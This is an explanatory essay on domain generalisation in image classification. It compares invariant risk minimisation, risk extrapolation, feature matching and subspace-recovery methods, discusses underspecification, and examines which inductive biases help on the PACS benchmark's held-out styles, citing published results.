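IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. It chooses both to

minimise Σₑ R(w∘Φ, Pₑ) over the source domains e,

subject to the constraint that no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk than w in any source domain. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given the features is the same in every source domain.

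Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small regression problem. A cause has variance v, the label is the cause plus noise of variance v, and an effect is the label plus noise of variance 1. In one source domain v is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictor of the label in each domain has these coefficients:

| Inputs used | Domain with v = 10 | Domain with v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
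| Cause only | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | cause 0.09, effect 0.91 | cause 0.05, effect 0.95 |

Of the predictors that use at least one input, only the one that uses the cause alone has the same coefficient in both domains, so IRM selects it. Its mean squared errors on the source domains are 10 and 20, while predicting from the effect gives errors below 1. A predictor that ignores both inputs is also the same in both domains, which is why the objective includes the risk as well.

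The constraint is hard to enforce because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each domain. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier at multiplication by 1 and add a penalty for each domain in which slightly rescaling the output would lower the risk.

Feature matching holds the distribution of the features constant across domains. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) include a second classifier that predicts from the features which domain an image came from, and training adjusts the features until this classifier fails. Correlation alignment (CORAL) matches the means and covariances of the features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) methods reduce a distance between whole distributions. According to *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021), these algorithms rely on the assumption that the useful features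 have the same distribution in every domain once the label is known.

Some versions ignore the label and match the overall distribution of features across domains, which causes errors when a class is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose that 25 per cent of photographs and 5 per cent of paintings show people. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "person" equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 20 per cent.

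Risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), holds the risk itself constant. One version, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ R(f, Pₑ) + β · Var(R(f, Pₑ)),

where the variance is taken over the source domains. As β grows without limit, only predictors with equal risk in every source domain remain.

These three kinds of constancy can lead to different choices from the same data. In the regression example, matching rules out the cause because its variance is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. V-REx ranks the effect above the cause because a predictor that outputs the effect has a risk of 1 in both domains, whereas one that outputs the cause has risks of 10 and 20. The two source domains therefore do not determine which relation counts as invariant until someone decides what should stay constant.

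### Why two domains can expose colour

The criteria agree on Colored MNIST, and two source domains are enough in principle. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit version of the problem, a classifier's accuracy on a domain is a + b·c, where c is the share of images on which colour gives the right label, and a and b depend on the classifier. The source domains have c = 0.9 and c = 0.8. If a classifier is equally accurate on both, b must be 0, so its accuracy is the same for every value of c, including c = 0.1 in the reversed target domain. The most accurate classifier with b = 0 is the digit rule, at 75 per cent.

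V-REx finds this rule if β is large enough. With error rates as risks, the colour rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.2, so its objective is 0.3 + 0.0025β. The digit rule has a risk of 0.25 in both domains, so its objective is 0.5, which is lower once β exceeds 80. IRM can also reject colour, because colour is less reliable in the second source domain than in the first. This difference remains when a rule uses both bits, because when they disagree, the label matches the colour 75 per cent of the time in the first domain and 57 per cent in the second.

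The argument depends on knowing that colour is the only thing that can vary. Suppose that pen-stroke thickness also predicted the label 85 per cent of the time in both source domains. Stroke thickness would then pass all the tests above, and nothing in the source domains would show that its relation to the label reverses in the target.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a less favourable experiment with coloured digits, in which IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. Each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one source domain and 40 to 60 in the other. If no two labels shared a colour, colour identified the label in both domains, so nothing in the source data would have led IRM to discard it.

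### Counting constraints

Now suppose that domains can differ in ten spurious features. Each feature has mean m for one class and −m for the other, and m varies by domain. The source domains then supply three lists of ten means, μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. A weighted sum of the features, with weights p, looks invariant if p·μ₁ = p·μ₂ = p·μ₃. This amounts to two equations,

p·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0 and p·(μ₁ − μ₃) = 0,

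in ten unknowns. At least eight independent directions satisfy both equations, however many images each domain supplies, and any of the eight may change in a fourth domain.

In the following case, the directions that look invariant are simply the last eight features.

| Domain | Mean of feature 1 | Mean of feature 2 | Mean of each of features 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
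| Source 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose there is also one truly invariant feature, with a mean of 1 in every domain, and that every feature has independent normal noise of variance 1. A learner that compares means discards features 1 and 2 and keeps the other nine. If it adds these up and predicts from the sign of the sum, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time on every source domain and 1 per cent on the target. The invariant feature alone would be 84 per cent accurate on all four domains.

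Each further source domain can remove one more direction, so eliminating all ten spurious features by comparing means takes at least eleven domains. Fewer are enough if one change affects many features at once. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations with ten causes of the label, ten effects and three source domains, so the numbers of spurious features and domains match the example above. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every version of the experiment, usually by orders of magnitude. The domains differed in one number, the noise level, and changing it altered how all ten effects related to the label. The count of eight therefore applies when the spurious features can vary independently and the learner can compare only one mean per domain.

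### Results that identify the invariant features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a version of this counting result for IRM. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and both invariant and spurious features follow normal distributions whose means change sign with the label. The means and variances of the spurious features vary across domains, while those of the invariant features do not. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from n source domains.

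Let n be the number of training domains and s the number of spurious dimensions. If the mixture is linear and n is greater than s, any useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If n is at most s and the source means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint but still uses s + 1 − n spurious directions. With three domains and ten spurious dimensions, that is again eight spurious directions.

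The construction works even when the spurious features are distributed differently in each domain. When n equals s, Rosenfeld and colleagues find a weighted sum of the spurious features whose mean is proportional to the noise variance in each source domain. The best coefficient for this sum depends only on the ratio of mean to variance, so it is the same in every source domain, even though the sum's distribution changes. Using the sum alongside the invariant features also lowers the risk on the source domains, so IRM selects a predictor that uses it over one that uses invariant features alone.

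The guarantee does not hold for non-linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features when an image's spurious features lie close to those of a source domain, and uses all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious dimensions, this predictor can differ from a purely invariant one on fewer than four in a million source images, so the penalty in the practical version of IRM is almost zero. On a target far from every source, it behaves like a predictor trained by ERM. If the spurious features reverse their relation to the label there, it can be wrong about 97 per cent of the time. REx and similar objectives fail in the same way.

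This theorem proves that some bad predictor satisfies the objective almost perfectly, but leaves open whether training would find it. The failure also requires a target far from the sources. If the sources covered the space of possible domains, the guarantee would hold again, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that we could then expect ERM to do just as well.

Later methods need fewer domains because they rely on stronger assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two algorithms for the linear model. ISR-Mean computes the mean of one class in each domain, removes the directions in which these means vary and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It needs s + 1 domains, as IRM does, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation.

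ISR-Cov compares covariances instead. In the model, the spurious features have the same variance in every direction within a domain, and this variance changes between domains. Subtracting one domain's covariance matrix from another's cancels the contribution of the invariant features and leaves only that of the spurious ones. Two domains are then enough, however many spurious dimensions there are. This result depends on the equal-variance assumption, which implies that a change in any spurious direction comes with a change in all of them. If the variance changed in only two of ten spurious directions, the other eight would cancel as well, and the algorithm would treat them as invariant.

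In simulations with five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once it had more than five domains, and ISR-Cov did so with two when the variances differed. Results are harder to interpret on Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs that show water birds and land birds against both kinds of background. For a network trained by ERM, ISR-Cov raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9 to 82.5 per cent, and ISR-Mean raised it to 76.1. With features from CLIP, a network pretrained on other data, ISR-Mean raised it from 53.0 to 71.8 per cent, while ISR-Cov reached only 55.8. The assumption that suits one set of features may therefore not suit another. Every combination also occurs in the training data, although water birds on land appear only 56 times, so Waterbirds tests accuracy on rare cases within known domains.

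The number of domains required also depends on the number of classes. The two classes in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model are mirror images of each other, so the second adds no information about which features vary. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) allows each of k classes to have its own means, which reduces the number of domains required to s/k, rounded up, plus one. PACS has seven classes, and three domains provide two differences per class. That gives up to 14 directions, which would be enough to expose all ten spurious features in the example.

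That calculation requires each class to change in its own way from one domain to the next. If going from photographs to cartoons flattens the shading of dogs, houses and guitars alike, the seven classes all show much the same difference. Networks also produce far more than ten features. ResNet-18, a common choice for PACS, describes each image with 512 numbers. If 500 of these were spurious, the formula would require 73 domains.

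Chen and colleagues drop the assumption of equal variances and let each domain's spurious covariance be any bounded matrix plus a random component. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of domains and keeps as many directions as possible whose covariances match across the group. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so the number of rounds and domains needed grows only with the logarithm of s. ERM and IRM still fail in this model when there are no more domains than spurious dimensions. But each round of the algorithm needs at least two new domains, so the three training domains in PACS are enough for only one round.

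| Method | What it assumes about the spurious features | Domains for 10 spurious dimensions | Domains for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear | their means vary independently, apart from degenerate cases | 11 | 501 |
| ISR-Mean | their means vary independently | 11 | 501 |
| ISR-Mean extended to seven classes | their means also vary independently between classes | 3 | 73 |
| ISR-Cov | their variance changes equally in all directions | 2 | 2 |
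| Iterative feature matching | their covariances have a random component | of the order of log s | of the order of log s |

All of these results assume a linear mixture and unlimited images from each domain. Three domains are enough under some of the assumptions and far too few under others, and PACS does not specify which assumptions hold. A researcher could check whether the variance of some measured feature changes between photographs and cartoons. But the assumptions also cover features that have not changed across the training domains, and those are the ones that matter for sketches.

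### Invariance that fails to transfer, or costs too much

Trained networks show both problems. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan and colleagues divide the error on unseen domains into four parts. A model may fit even the source domains poorly. Its features may not separate the classes in the target domain, whatever classifier is used. The features may separate the classes within each domain, but no single classifier works for both the sources and the target. Or such a classifier may exist, but training selects another. The researchers use labelled target data to distinguish these cases, so the diagnosis is available only after the test.

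They measure invariance by how accurately a classifier can tell from the features which domain an image belongs to. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms made the source domains indistinguishable but not the unseen ones, which is a direct failure of premise 2. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, stronger regularisation increased invariance across all domains, including unseen ones, but the features became worse at separating the classes there. The largest source of error varied with the method, the dataset and the length of training.

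Matching features across domains can also fail when the wrong classes are matched. If the features of dogs in one domain coincide with those of horses in another, and vice versa, the two domains look alike overall, but a shared classifier still fails. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. They got better results by keeping a representation fixed and improving only the classifier on top of it.

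*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why requiring invariance can discard useful information. Suppose that a representation must have exactly the same distribution within each class across all the source domains. Each additional domain adds constraints and removes none, so the maximum information the representation can carry about the label stays the same or falls. Features that only some of the domains share are lost first. If elephants were grey in photographs and paintings but any colour in cartoons, a learner that required invariance across all three would discard greyness.

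Whether discarding this information is a loss depends on the target domain. Greyness would be useless for pencil sketches but helpful for another set of photographs. The theorem concerns information about labels in general and does not imply that accuracy on a new domain must fall, since some of the discarded information may be spurious. In the experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy rose and then fell as they added source domains. Part of the fall may have occurred because they fixed the training budget, so each domain received a smaller share of it.

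Their remedy is to give a network several components, called experts, each of which enforces invariance only within a subset of the domains. A router sets each expert's weight for a given image. This retains more information, but the unproved step is now the routing. The router must assign a sketch to experts on the basis of photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the assignment is right only if the sketch resembles the subset it is matched with in the relevant way.

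### Conditions that three domains cannot verify

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what would guarantee success when there are few domains. They define success as finding a single predictor that is optimal in every domain of the family. In their model, causal factors determine the label, while other factors affect only the image. They assume that an image contains enough information to determine how likely each label is, and that the source domains together show every value of the causal factors. For PACS, the second assumption would mean that any shape a sketched horse might have already occurs among the photographs, paintings and cartoons.

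A predictor that is optimal on all the source domains is then optimal everywhere if any one of these conditions also holds:

- its features depend only on the causal factors;
- the source domains cover every combination of causal and other factors;
- it remains optimal after every transformation of the images that leaves the causal factors unchanged.

With three PACS styles, the second condition fails by design, because the benchmark withholds a whole style from training. Checking either of the other two conditions requires already knowing which aspects of an image are causal. Vuong and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with few training domains, and they regard methods that try to satisfy those conditions as attempts to make success more likely.

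Vuong and colleagues also identify two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal on every source domain, and its features must keep all the image's information about the causal factors. A method that pursues invariance can violate the second condition, because a representation that erases the differences between photographs and cartoons may also erase details of shape, which no later classifier can recover. They argue that conventional methods often fail to beat ERM for this reason, and that ensembles, which combine several networks, do better because they preserve more information about the causal factors.

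Their definition has no solution on Colored MNIST, because no predictor is optimal in all three domains. When colour and digit disagree, the best guess follows the colour in both source domains, but it follows the digit in the target domain, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. PACS fits the definition much better, because its labels do not depend on the domain.

### One true rule and its rivals

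If style never changes the label, some rule classifies all four PACS domains correctly. This leads to a serious objection to the whole argument, which is that a learner only has to find this rule, and that worries about spurious features in artificial examples with noisy labels are irrelevant.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the idea in a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma, at the end of their paper. Eric argues that people label images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label is nearly the same everywhere. Irma concludes that ERM has a good chance of succeeding on such problems. Eric later adds that if some available classifier makes no errors in any domain, it is reasonable to look for one that makes no errors on the source domains, although this would require data from many domains. Earlier in the dialogue, Irma says that without prior knowledge,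 there is no reason to expect success on inputs outside the range of the training data.

A short construction shows why the existence of a true rule does not make it identifiable. Let t be the true rule, and let g be a rule that agrees with t on every photograph, painting and cartoon but calls every sketch a guitar. Take the output of each rule as its only feature. On the source domains, the output of g always equals the label, so

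- the expected label given the output is the same in every source domain, as IRM requires;
- the output has the same distribution within each class, as class-by-class matching requires;
- the risk is zero in every source domain, as V-REx requires.

The true rule t meets these requirements in the same way, so none of the methods can distinguish it from g by how the two rules behave on the sources, even with another million photographs, paintings and cartoons. There are many rivals like g, because ten sketches can be labelled in 7¹⁰ ways, or about 282 million, and each labelling is compatible with perfect accuracy on the other three styles.

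A network is unlikely to learn a rule as contrived as g, but it might learn a more natural one with the same flaw. For example, a classifier that recognises animals by fur, colouring and shading could make no errors on the source domains and still give arbitrary answers for bare outlines.

The solution proposed in the dialogue is to assume that the invariant rule has a simple structure, such as a linear classifier on top of suitable features, so that a rule that fits the sources also holds beyond them. This assumption would count against g, which needs a special clause for sketches, but not against a rule based on fur and shading, which may well be simpler than one based on shape.

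## How large shifts leave room for rival inductive biases

A preference for simple rules does little harm when the target domain resembles the source domains, because rules that agree on the sources then mostly agree on the target too. Such rules can disagree more when the target is further from the sources.

### Measuring the shift in PACS

Li and colleagues measured the shift in two ways. For the first, they passed every image through a network trained on photographs, averaged the resulting features over each domain, and rescaled the averages to sum to 1, like probabilities. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each source P and the target Q,

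KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)),

which is zero when the two sets of averages are identical and grows as they diverge. The weighted average over the sources was clearly larger for PACS than for VLCS, the older photographic benchmark. This measure reduces each domain to a single average, so it cannot detect differences in spread. But a plot of individual images gave the same impression, since the PACS images separated by domain and the VLCS images largely overlapped.

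The second measure is the accuracy lost when a network is trained on the pooled sources and tested on the target, compared with one trained and tested on the same domain. Li and colleagues found an average loss of 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. On PACS, the network trained on the pooled sources averaged 67.05 per cent over the four targets, which implies a within-domain average of about 87. Its accuracy was 87.70 per cent on photographs, which resemble its pretraining images, but only 54.07 on sketches.

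The 20.2 points depend on the network and its training as well as on the images. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) trained the same architecture, AlexNet, on the pooled PACS sources, and its accuracy averaged 71.80 per cent. If within-domain accuracy stayed the same, this higher average alone would reduce the measured shift by almost a quarter.

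Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, separate two components of a shift. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the rule that labels them. Their metric for covariate shift is the discrepancy distance,

sup |L_source(h₁, h₂) − L_target(h₁, h₂)|,

where L(h₁, h₂) is the expected loss between the outputs of two classifiers, and the supremum is over all pairs in a given class. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, L is simply how often the two classifiers disagree. When the class contains every possible classifier, the distance is 0 for identical input distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. Photographs and sketches are close to the second case, so there are two classifiers that agree on practically every photograph and disagree on practically every sketch.

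Concept shift is how often the source's labelling rule disagrees with the target's. Zhang and colleagues calculate this on the source inputs and on the target inputs, and report both the smaller and the larger value. If one true rule labels all four PACS styles, both values are zero. But if someone estimated the labelling rule for photographs by training a network on them, and then applied it to sketches, the result would depend partly on the network's inductive bias.

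Zhang and colleagues argue that a large covariate shift is desirable in a benchmark if the concept shift is small, and they prove two error bounds to support this. A large shift makes methods easier to tell apart, but a method's score may then depend mainly on how well its inductive bias happens to suit the target domain.

### What determines the output far from the sources

Training adjusts a predictor to reduce its loss on the source images. A small linear example shows what happens to the parts of the predictor that this loss does not constrain. Suppose that the output is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are two features of an image, and that in every source image b is 0 and the correct output is a. The derivative of the squared error with respect to w₂ is

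2(w₁a + w₂b − a) · b,

which is always 0 on the source data. Training moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its initial value. Now take a target image with a = 1 and b = 3.

| Choice made before or during training | Weight on b | Output on the target image |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight of 0.5, no regularisation | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Initial weight of −0.5, no regularisation | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slight penalty on large weights | 0 | about 1 |
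| Augmentation that varies b at random and keeps the label | 0 | 1 |
| Architecture that uses the same weight for a and b | 1 | 4 |

All five predictors fit the source data exactly or almost exactly. The penalty and the augmentation give the right answer if the correct output on the target is still a, and the shared weight does if it is a + b. With b = 0.1 instead of 3, the outputs would range only from 0.95 to 1.1, so the choice of predictor would hardly matter.

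In a deep network, the same weights process many features, so training on photographs changes the output on sketches. How the output changes still depends on the architecture, augmentation, regularisation and initial weights, because no sketch contributes to the loss.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the general version of this argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use a spurious feature, as on Colored MNIST. When an image contains enough information to determine its label, as in PACS, a predictor with the right bias may be among the best on the sources, but the procedure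 cannot distinguish it from the others.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic with transmission rate β and average infectious period D. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.2 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. At the peak, about 15 per cent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 1.5 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early simulated data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

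They then trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, versions with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

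| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two networks disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected whenever accuracy falls, because two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

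An experiment with medical images came closer to domain generalisation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in images of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation, and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set. They also compared how closely two of the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. The two networks were similar in this respect on each familiar camera but differed markedly on the new one.

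Changing the seed shifts accuracy by a few points at most in these experiments, far less than the 20-point drop on PACS. D'Amour and colleagues call changing the seed a conservative test because it samples only a small part of the set of equally good predictors. Researchers who work on PACS deliberately change much more than the seed.

### The biases offered for PACS

Each common proposal makes a network less sensitive to some kinds of change, and so amounts to a guess about how the target will differ from the sources.

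| Bias | What it removes or favours | Target it should help | Target it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape over texture | favours outlines and the arrangement of parts | sketches, silhouettes | classes with similar outlines, such as horses and zebras |
| Style transfer | makes colour and texture unreliable as cues | drawings, paintings | classes that differ mainly in surface |
| Mixing images and labels | favours outputs that change evenly between training images | a domain between the sources | a domain outside their range |
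| Colour jitter, greyscale | weakens or removes colour | pencil sketches | ripe and unripe fruit |
| Frequency-based augmentation | weakens cues in contrast and texture | new lighting or surface patterns | fabrics that differ in their weave |
| Suppression of dominant features | favours weaker cues | a domain that lacks the strongest source cue | a domain where only that cue is reliable |
| Flat minima | favours weights whose near neighbours also fit | a domain that changes the loss only slightly | a domain that reverses a cue used by all those neighbours |

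Cappio Borlino and colleagues report results for several of these biases on each PACS target. In the rotation column below, a ResNet-18 network also had to predict the angle by which an image had been rotated, a task intended to focus it on the object's structure. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images, or of their features, with labels averaged in the same proportions. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

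| Target | Baseline | Rotation | Mixup of pixels | Mixup of features | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 77.28 | 78.16 | 78.09 | 81.20 | 82.73 |
| Cartoon | 73.89 | 76.64 | 71.08 | 76.41 | 77.97 |
| Photo | 95.83 | 95.57 | 93.85 | 96.31 | 94.95 |
| Sketch | 67.01 | 72.20 | 66.58 | 69.67 | 81.61 |
| Mean | 78.50 | 80.64 | 77.40 | 80.90 | 84.32 |

Style transfer did best on three targets but slightly worse than the baseline on photographs. Sketches account for 63 per cent of the rise in its mean accuracy. Rotation also helped most on sketches. Pixel-level Mixup made little difference to sketches here, but with AlexNet it reduced accuracy on them from 59.75 to 51.18 per cent. These results fit the idea that Mixup prepares a network for images between the source domains, and sketches lie outside that range.

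The style transfer works by adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). An encoder network converts one image, which supplies the content, and another, which supplies the style, into features arranged in channels. In each channel, AdaIN changes the content features f_c to

σ(f_s) · (f_c − μ(f_c)) / σ(f_c) + μ(f_s),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and f_s are the style features. A decoder turns the result back into an image that keeps the original label. In the ResNet-18 experiments, this altered version replaced the original 90 per cent of the time.

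Every style came from the source domains, so when sketches were the target, training included no sketch-like style. The improvement is easier to explain as the removal of a feature. Suppose colour identified seven equally common classes perfectly. If 90 per cent of images then received a colour at random, colour would identify the class only about 23 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9/7). A network trained on these images would need another cue, most obviously shape. Cappio Borlino and colleagues also tried an AdaIN model trained on outside photographs and paintings. The AlexNet average was 78.05 per cent instead of 77.31, a difference within the variation between runs.

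They then added style transfer to four recent domain generalisation methods, all of which had beaten the ResNet-18 baseline without it. All four improved, but none beat the baseline when it was given the same augmentation. Their original advantage may therefore have come partly from reducing reliance on style, which the augmentation does more directly.

The benefit of style transfer also depends on the benchmark. On Office-Home, it raised accuracy on clipart by 5.4 points but lowered it by 0.7 on real-world photographs. On VLCS, where every domain consists of photographs, average accuracy barely changed, from 72.49 to 72.31 per cent. Cappio Borlino and colleagues say this is because VLCS domains do not differ mainly in style.

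Frequency-based augmentation has a similar purpose. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The augmentation mixes the amplitudes of two images but keeps the phases of one, which hold much of the information about where its edges are. The method is based on the guess that a new domain will change the amplitudes more than the phases.

A method can suppress dominant features without anyone naming the unwanted feature. At each training step, Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) switches off the features with the largest gradients, which are those where a change would most affect the loss. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks a network's parameters by the square of their mean gradient across a batch of images, divided by the variance. Gradients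 of 3, 1, 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, for a ratio of 4. Gradients of 5, −1, 5 and −1 have the same mean but a ratio of only 0.44. The method suppresses activations associated with the highest ratios, which belong to the parameters whose gradients are most consistent across images.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues hope that the network will then learn less dominant features, which "might correspond to domain-invariant features". They give a theoretical argument relating a high ratio to good performance on new data, but they assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so applying the argument to sketches takes a further guess. If shape were already the dominant cue in the source domains, the method would push the network away from it. They observe that the best proportion to suppress differs between domains.

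Some methods, such as averaging the weights from many training steps, seek flat minima, where the weights can change slightly without raising the training loss much. This may help if moving to the target domain has an effect similar to a small change in the weights. But a network that relies on colour can also be at a flat minimum, so flatness alone does not favour shape.

### One bias applied to several targets

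The effect of discarding colour is easiest to follow with only two classes. Suppose that every elephant in the source domains is grey, every horse is brown, and the two also have clearly different outlines. Three classifiers make no errors on the sources:

- a colour rule, which calls anything without brown an elephant;
- an outline rule, which a network might learn from greyscale images;
- a combined rule, which uses colour if the image has any brown or grey surface and the outline if it is a bare line drawing.

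Three possible targets each contain equal numbers of elephants and horses. The sketches have no colour, and the outline indicates the right animal 80 per cent of the time. In the distant photographs, the animals are small and blurred, so the outline is right only 55 per cent of the time, while colour is right 90 per cent of the time. In the cartoons, the artist has chosen brown or grey at random, and the outline is right 80 per cent of the time.

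| Accuracy (%) | Sources | Sketches | Distant photographs | Cartoons in random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 100 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Outline rule | 100 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Combined rule | 100 | 80 | 90 | 50 |

On sketches, discarding colour through augmentation raises accuracy by 30 points over the colour rule, because the sketches, like the augmented training images, have no colour. On distant photographs, it lowers accuracy by 35 points, because colour is the best evidence available. The combined rule does well on both but fails when colours are present and misleading. All three rules score perfectly on the source data, which are the same in every case.

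The opposite effects also occur in practice. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that random changes of colour were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, two datasets of simple objects, but reduced accuracy on Camelyon-17, the tissue images from several hospitals. Colour varies between domains in Camelyon-17 too, because hospitals stain tissue differently, and that variation alone might have suggested discarding colour.

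### Sorting shifts by kind

A natural response is to identify the kind of shift first and then choose a suitable bias. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose two kinds, both defined over features z that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the training and test distributions, p and q:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label y:

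D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If colour does not match the label in 10 per cent of training images and 90 per cent of test images, and both colours are equally common, D_cor is 0.8 and D_div is 0. Ye and colleagues estimated 0.67 and 0 for this version of Colored MNIST. When they instead coloured the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

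By their estimates, diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon-17, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a modified version of the face dataset CelebA, and NICO, the predecessor of NICO++. This supports the earlier distinction between Colored MNIST and PACS. Predictions also depend more on the inductive bias under diversity shift, because the labelled source data contain no examples of the new features.

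Ye and colleagues compared 16 algorithms on these datasets. They gave an algorithm +1 for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and −1 for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. The last two columns show the totals for each kind of shift.

| Method | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Colored MNIST (%) | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
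| ERM | 81.5 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 0 | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 43.6 | 28.6 | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 38.3 | 50.7 | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 42.3 | 30.5 | +1 | −2 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 40.7 | 56.3 | −1 | +1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 42.0 | 60.2 | −1 | 0 |

No algorithm had a positive total for both kinds of shift. However, the scoring exaggerates some small differences. SagNet, a network designed to rely less on style, received a full point on PACS for a lead of 0.1 over ERM, because ERM's standard error there rounds to zero.

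Knowing the kind of shift would not settle the choice either. MMD beat ERM on PACS and Office-Home but scored 4.3 points below it on Terra Incognita, although diversity shift dominates in all three. Ye and colleagues say it is unclear whether datasets with the same dominant shift follow a consistent pattern. They also estimate the shift by first training a network to distinguish source examples from target examples, but the learner has no target examples.

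Wiles and colleagues use a different classification. They describe each image by attributes, such as an object's shape and colour, and assume that the same process turns attributes into images everywhere. Domains differ only in how common each combination of attributes is. This allows three kinds of shift:

- spurious correlation, where two attributes go together in training but not in testing;
- low-data drift, where some values of an attribute are rare in training;
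- unseen data shift, where some values are absent from training.

If style counts as an attribute, holding out the PACS sketches creates an unseen data shift. Assuming that the source and target share a process also defines a relation between them, which the PACS task leaves unstated.

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compares 19 methods on six datasets, which do not include PACS, using more than 85,000 trained models. Some methods improved on ERM, especially pretraining and data augmentation, but no method was always best. CycleGAN, which learns to change one attribute of an image and keep the others, was the most reliable for spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet was the most reliable for low-data drift. Pretraining was also among the best for unseen data shift overall, but augmentation or DANN did better on Camelyon-17, and a change of architecture did better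 on images from wildlife cameras.

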